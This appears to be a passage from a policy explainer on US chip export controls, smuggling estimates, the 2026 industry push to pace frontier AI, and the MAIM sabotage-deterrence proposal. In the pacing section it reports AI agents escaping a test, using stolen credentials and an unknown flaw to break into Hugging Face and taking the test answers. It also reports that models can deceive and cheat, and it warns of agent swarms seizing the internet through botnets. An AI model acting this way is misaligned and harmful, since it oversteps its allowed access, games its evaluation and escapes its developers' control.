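| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Unrestricted until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Unrestricted until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

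In December 2024 BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. At the same time, it added 140 firms to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

### The diffusion rule and the reversals over the H20 and H200

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control sales of AI chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, would have let 18 close allies buy freely and given most other countries quotas, typically about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. It would also have restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights. The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres under US or allied control. After protests from industry and American partners, the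 Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The Trump administration's policy towards China changed direction twice within a year. In April 2025 it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese regulators then questioned whether the chip contained a back door and discouraged companies from buying it. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

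The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20 and more than three times the 2022 limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for sales of such chips to China with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

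China has bought few H200s. Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 reached the mainland in the first 11 months. Beijing had been urging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Chinese developers still wanted more compute, since they were renting and smuggling far more chips than this at the same time. One Singaporean company, Megaspeed, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

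### The November 2026 rule on renting

The controls applied to where chips went and who owned them, so a Chinese company could not import an H100 without a licence but could legally rent thousands in Malaysia from an owner based elsewhere. In *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that American officials were mapping this trade after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Pressure grew in November over Megaspeed, which officials suspect of diverting chips to China. The company denies smuggling.

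A new rule came into force on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced it as a measure on "American Super Intelligence Technology", meaning AI chips and servers in general, and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main provisions:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is.
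- Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading customers across sites.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
- Most of the unenforced diffusion rule is formally repealed.

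The threshold of 12 million TPP is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would need more than 50 years to repeat the training of Grok 4. The rule would therefore cover any serious training run, along with many smaller uses. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

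*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that, before the deadline, Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and banks suspended loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). However, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*. A bill to bring remote access under export control law has passed the House of Representatives (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

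### How many chips get through

All estimates of chip smuggling are indirect because smugglers conceal their sales. In a June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist combined press reports and online listings in a probabilistic model. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and investigative reporting, which alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 also allows for undetected shipments.

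Customs records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reads the gap as consistent with smuggling on that scale. Such gaps can also come from differences in how customs offices count. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. As further evidence, Nanos and colleagues cite the price of servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia, which averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China have a total power demand of over 1.5 gigawatts. At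 about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s, within Epoch AI's range.

In individual cases, buyers with no obvious need for AI chips have easily obtained them. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would need over 100 megawatts of power, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centres. Chinese financing filings appear to show Moonshot renting banned servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips, though it later said it had located substantially all of them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traces chips to purchases by Chinese universities.

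Smuggling increased when the legal supply shrank. Wu and Olcott (2025) reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia processors reached China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### What the controls caused

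Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A year later, in its paper on the V3.2 model, the company attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to having less compute for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research. These complaints are credible because they are embarrassing to make, though developers everywhere want more chips.

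It is harder to say how much compute China would have had without the controls. Before 2022, Nvidia earned between a fifth and a quarter of its data-centre revenue in China. China has received about 10% of the AI compute delivered since then, even counting smuggled and Chinese-made chips. A crude reading is that the controls have halved China's share. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, so halving a country's supply sets it back by about nine months. This estimate probably overstates the controls' effect, because American spending on data centres rose enormously after ChatGPT's release and would have reduced China's share anyway. Chinese AI developers also have much less revenue to spend on chips.

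Some evidence cited against the controls concerns events that predate them or fell outside their limits. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well past the controls' 14-nanometre threshold. But SMIC had been selling 7-nanometre chips before October 2022, and the Dutch government had kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many people in January 2025, but the company had trained the underlying model on H800s, which China could legally import until late 2023. R1 is therefore evidence that the first thresholds were badly drawn, but much weaker evidence about the later ones.

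The limits on chip-making equipment and memory seem to have had the clearest effect. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Chinese buyers legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips. Huawei's output has grown since, but Nvidia's has grown much faster, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory still limits how many chips Chinese firms can finish.

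### Self-reliance and rare earths

Supporters of the controls argue that they preserve the American lead in the area where China finds it hardest to catch up. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also argues that while demand exceeds what factories can make, every chip sold to China is one that an American or allied customer cannot have. It made this argument in 2025 against selling China the B30A, a proposed chip with more than 12 times the power of the H20.

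Critics, including Nvidia, reply that the controls give Chinese chip makers a protected market. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, puts Nvidia's share of China's AI server chip market at 55% in 2025, down from about 95% in 2022, with Chinese makers at 41%. Supporters can answer that China was determined to replace foreign chips long before 2022, as its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 shows, and that Huawei is short of machines and memory rather than customers. Selling more H200s to China would not end Huawei's subsidies. But guaranteed demand makes it safer to invest in new factories and tools, which take five or ten years to pay off.

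Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 rules as a wager that time and innovation were on America's side. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a temporary chip shortage in China could last through the whole decisive period, and the chips Huawei can make in 2035 would hardly matter. If it takes 15 years, the controls may have created a stronger rival and lost their effect too early.

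The other main objection is that China can retaliate. It mines about 70% of the world's rare earths and refines about 90%, and manufacturers need them for the magnets in cars, missiles and chip-making machines. Beijing began with other minerals, requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023. It banned exports of both to the United States the day after the American rules of December 2024. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that China also stopped sales of critical minerals to American military users.

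China restricted exports of the rare earths themselves in April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, and within weeks a shortage of magnets stopped a Ford plant in Chicago. At the end of September the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced far wider controls, its own version of the foreign direct product rule. They would have required Chinese permission for goods made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the American rule until November 2026, and China suspended its October measures for a year.

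Chip controls provoked only part of this retaliation, since the most damaging steps were responses to tariffs and the wider blacklist. But the threat of retaliation has affected how strictly Washington enforces its chip rules. When the Treasury complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News.

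### Whether controls help or hinder an agreement

An agreement to limit frontier AI would need each side to have something the other wants. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese limits on training. The controls also give the United States more time to slow its own AI development, to the extent that China's progress depends on American chips. And because they keep production of the best chips in a few allied factories, inspectors would have fewer places to start counting chips.

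The United States has so far traded access to its chips for things other than limits on Chinese AI. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the return of the H20 to a deal on rare-earth magnets, and later arrangements gave the US government a share of Nvidia's revenue. Chip access may also be losing value as a bargaining tool, since Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200 once it was on offer. Access to newer chips and rented data centres would probably still be worth a lot to China, judging by what its companies pay to get round the rules.

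The controls also give China reason to think that the United States wants to keep it behind permanently, which makes any offer of mutual restraint harder to believe. Anthropic's 2028 scenario, in which tighter controls produce a growing American lead, would be unlikely to reassure Beijing. Supporters of the controls answer that China has little reason to accept limits while it expects to catch up, and that a clear disadvantage would persuade it to negotiate. This is possible, but a state that is behind can also decide that it must build its own chips before signing any agreement.

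Smuggling creates a more practical problem, because chips that enter China through shell companies appear on no list that inspectors could use. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents. They could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about three weeks if they were gathered in one place and run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. But they are scattered among many owners, and Beijing itself may not know where they all are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among American policymakers in checking the location of chips after sale. Such checks could help a future treaty as well as today's controls, but they would do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered.

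## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development

In 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies asked governments to help slow the technology they were competing to build. Most of them wanted pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. They worried most about automated AI research, in which AI is used to improve AI. People in the industry also call this recursive self-improvement, because each model helps build a more capable successor.

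### From Davos to the July statement

Two of these leaders discussed a slowdown in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said a somewhat slower pace would help society get the transition right but would require international coordination. Amodei said he too would like more time but couldn't slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out.

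In June, Anthropic published a paper on recursive self-improvement. According to the summary by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Claude models were already writing most of the company's new code, and the world had no tools for deliberately slowing the acceleration of AI development if it continued. The same month, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI.

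Alarm grew in July when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. Nolan reports that the agents used an unknown software flaw and stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

On 28 July employees of the competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,386. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According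 to Fist and Khan, the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the statement.

The signatories did not promise to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, such knowledge has some value even without a commitment. But signing required little of them, and the list provided no assurance about China.

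### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In early September, people inside the companies issued sharper warnings, several of which appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Three days after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI pursue what its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

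Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that more capable agents could repeat the Hugging Face attack. Within six to 12 months, he wrote, a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

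Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

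Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Every frontier company would give a team from an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lasting access similar to an employee's. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), evaluators at Anthropic, which committed to this step at once, can publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

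Anthropic already publishes risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Dario Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The plan's other two steps need governments. In the first, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which could be legally difficult without government support. In the second, democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible of these agreements. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that a state would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only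 somewhat fast", and he compares the limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side with its deterrent.

### Slowing within a seven-month lead

Amodei holds that, until there is such an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. His reasoning, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), is that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead and would run the risks the Americans had been trying to avoid. If those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

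Epoch AI puts the average American lead over China at seven months. If China kept its present pace whatever American companies did, and they slowed to half speed, they would lose half a month of their lead every month and China would draw level after 14 months. If they slowed to 80% speed, China would need 35 months. In both cases, American models would by then be seven months behind where they would otherwise have been.

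Seven months is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. He therefore needs either a longer American lead, which is one reason he supports chip controls, or for China to slow down when the United States does. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that China would slow down somewhat, because its companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

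The effect depends on the share of China's progress that is homegrown, *h*. Suppose the rest speeds up and slows down with the American frontier. If American companies work at a fraction *s* of their normal speed, their lead shrinks by *h*(1 − *s*) months each month. A seven-month lead therefore lasts 7 / [*h*(1 − *s*)] months, and by the time China draws level, the slowdown has delayed American progress by 7/*h* months.

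| Homegrown share of China's progress | Total delay available | How long the lead lasts at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 28 months |
| 25% | 28 months | 56 months |

On this simple model, Amodei could gain a year if the homegrown share were about 58%, and two years if it were about 29%. The model overstates the time gained by pacing in one respect, because Chinese companies could keep copying existing American models.

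A government could easily allow a delay longer than its lead, because the lead is so hard to measure. In hacking, for example, the gap may be only four months, so a government that allowed a seven-month delay could unintentionally end up three months behind.

Bauschard objects that the word "lead" is too vague. A country can be ahead in benchmark scores and behind in robotics or manufacturing, and only a gap that changes what one side can do to the other matters militarily. This is a strong objection, because a rule that bases the slowdown on the size of the lead can't be applied until someone specifies which lead counts. He also finds it contradictory that Amodei fears AI may escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This criticism is weaker and only partly fair, since loss of control in China is one of the dangers listed in the passage he quotes.

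### Rivals agree and Trump refuses

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Leaders at Google, where Hassabis heads the AI laboratory, also agreed within 24 hours, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public.

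The administration had already taken the opposite view. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump rejected Amodei's idea on the grounds that it would give China a competitive advantage. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump called the idea's premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

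David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had made the argument about China in June, warning that overregulation could erase a US lead of six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Under Amodei's rule, the United States could lose no more than its lead, but this will not satisfy anyone who wants to keep all of it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026) summarises his further answer, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. To hold China back, Amodei supports three chip bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

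### Whether companies could slow down by themselves

Sacks also suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Amodei replied that everything depends on what a regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies in particular. Such rules would spare small firms, but a slowdown that applied to every frontier company could still protect whichever one was ahead when it began.

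After the September essay, Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. He would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than on government approval. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that strict European liability rules begin on 9 December. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, since no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale he fears.

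Sacks has a point about voluntary restraint. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, and Altman said the company could act on safety without a new law or an antitrust exemption. But the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Martin notes, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above $1 trillion. AI stocks fell in the week after the essay.

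Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, starts from the same incentives but concludes that the industry cannot police itself. Amodei modelled his evaluators on the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks obey their supervisors because the government can punish banks. He also notes that Amodei, despite his concern, did not delay Anthropic's share sale. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Embedded evaluators can usefully reveal that a company has broken a promise, but they have no power to make it comply.

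### Sanders and the case for going further

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic still speeds up the race to superintelligence by competing to set the best safety example, and that the example is "woefully inadequate". Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. If he is right, a seven-month delay may only postpone the disaster.

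Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has declared a national emergency over AI and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A ban would not require researchers to solve alignment by a deadline. But a ban only in the United States would outlast any lead it has over China, so anyone who accepts Amodei's reasoning would have to bring China into the ban first.

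In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping frontier development both infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### What companies and Congress had done by December

Evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic by November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, advocated similar steps across the industry. Amodei's second essay also proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei wants US states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports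 that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself.

Congress had passed no law of this kind. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress that week.

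Disputes between committees were still holding up legislation in late November, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had revised the outline of their FRONTIER Act, which would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a special Senate committee with the power to subpoena AI executives. Democrats will control both houses from January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

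## Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Pacing depends on companies and governments agreeing to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a kind of restraint that requires much less trust. They argued that each great power has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence if its rivals can sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

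Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, when their paper came out on 5 March 2025. The paper combines MAIM with two other policies, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, which is in both China's and America's interest. Competitiveness means building up national strength, for instance by making AI chips at home in case a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan. Most of the debate has been about MAIM.

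### From a rival's lead to sabotage

The argument for MAIM has six steps, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later defended against critics.

1. A state that alone had superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. Other states could not rely on its promises. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was for peaceful use.
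3. If the state lost control of its system, everyone else would be in danger too. A rival's project is therefore a threat whether it succeeds or fails.
4. Fully automated AI research, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one.
5. Rivals can stop such a project. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres that are hard to hide or bury, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for chips is fragile.
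6. Rivals will therefore sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeds. A government that understands this will not make one.

The paper orders the possible responses from mildest to most severe. A worried state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could go on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. The most severe step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. The milder steps give the other side a chance to back down before anyone is killed.

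### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a claim about how states behave and a proposal for how they should. The paper is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. Its abstract says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but a later passage calls it a dynamic "which may soon exist between major powers". An op-ed on the idea in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, claims only that MAIM "will become the default regime".

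The cautious version fits the evidence better. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither government yet seems to think in these terms. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which adoption matters as much as having the best model.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it attacked, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

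His figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. They leave out the outcome MAIM's supporters most hope for, in which the threat is so convincing that no attack happens.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making the standoff safer in several ways. States should:

- tell each other which kinds of AI project they would regard as destabilising, and keep discussing the boundary as the technology changes;
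- agree on the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war;
- maintain their ability to watch and disrupt rival projects;
- build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people;
- avoid hardening their projects against sabotage;
- learn to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots;
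- move over time from spying to agreed inspection.

Whether such a regime is desirable is a separate question from whether it will arise. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a long slowdown that sabotage forces on both countries, and an unimpeded American race to superintelligence. People who think researchers need many more years to solve alignment may accept some risk of war to gain that time, while those who expect alignment to be easy, or who dread a future shared with the Chinese Communist Party, will probably prefer the race.

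### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | Cities and armed forces | An AI project at first, other assets if the conflict escalates |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to give a rival dominance |
| Timing of the response | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| Visibility of the trigger | High, since satellites and radar detect missiles | Low, since much of the evidence is inside companies |
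| Recovery of the victim | Slow or impossible | Likely, by rebuilding and restarting from saved copies |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence reliable, such as an unmistakable trigger and weapons that survive a first strike. They judge that MAIM clearly fails four and may fail the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM works by preemption rather than retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. They add that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if its owner could never identify the saboteur.

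This answers the points about retaliation and attribution, but it makes the comparison with MAD less reassuring. During the Cold War each side could stay safe by doing nothing, because it could strike back if attacked. Under MAIM a government must decide, on incomplete evidence, to attack a country that has not attacked it. Mazarr says MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which rested on the futility of striking first.

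*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes another difference between a nuclear standoff and the AI race. In its model of a nuclear standoff, the gain needed to tempt a state into striking first rises in proportion to the damage of a nuclear war, so more destructive weapons make both sides more cautious. In the AI race, the severity of a disaster has no effect on a state's decision to deploy a risky system, because waiting does nothing to prevent a disaster that its rival may cause anyway. The model assumes that the loser cannot retaliate. MAIM might help here, since a state that could sabotage its rival would have an alternative to both waiting and racing.

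### When a state would strike

Whether to attack depends heavily on how close the rival seems to be. Suppose China thinks an American project is *m* months from superintelligence on average, and equally likely to finish at any time between now and 2*m* months from now. China can strike now, or wait six months and decide again.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, China loses 100 if the United States becomes dominant. A strike brings retaliation that does an average of 30 in harm. One strike in five also fails, leaving the United States dominant anyway, so China's expected loss from striking is 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 50.

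If China waits, the project has a probability of finishing within the six months of *p* = 3/*m*, for any *m* of at least three. If it does not finish, there is an even chance that talks or better intelligence remove the danger. If they do not, China strikes at the end of the six months, again with a loss of 50. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 100*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × 50, or 25 + 75*p*.

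| China's estimate | Chance the project finishes within six months | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12.5% | 34 | 50 | Wait |
| 12 months | 25% | 44 | 50 | Wait |
| 9 months | 33% | 50 | 50 | Either |
| 6 months | 50% | 63 | 50 | Strike |
| 3 months | 100% | 100 | 50 | Strike |

China strikes once its estimate falls below nine months. A new intelligence report can lower that estimate from 12 months to six even if the American project has not changed. The same arithmetic applies when the United States decides whether to strike a Chinese project.

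### Unclear red lines

A threat of attack deters only if the other side knows roughly what would trigger the attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests MAIM against standard conditions for deterrence and finds that its main problem is a lack of clear red lines. A state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A company that trains a better programming model, for example, also improves its ability to automate AI research, whether or not it intends to. Abecassis adds that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for a rival to respond.

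Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a very large number of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a usable red line, and that under most projections rivals would have months or years to react. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

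Vague threats can deter, but the power grid example does not fit MAIM very well. Everyone can see that a grid has failed, whereas automated research happens inside companies, and a rival must judge it before any harm occurs. Research is also being automated gradually, as Anthropic's growing reliance on Claude to write its code shows. MAIM therefore does not need an exact threshold, but it is still open to the salami slicing objection, that a state could advance in steps too small to provoke sabotage.

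### Poor visibility

Even a clear red line is useless if nobody can see when a rival crosses it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress because new algorithms also matter. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American policymakers, and its developers credited better algorithms for part of its success. Arnold fears that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack, or that it might overlook a real breakthrough.

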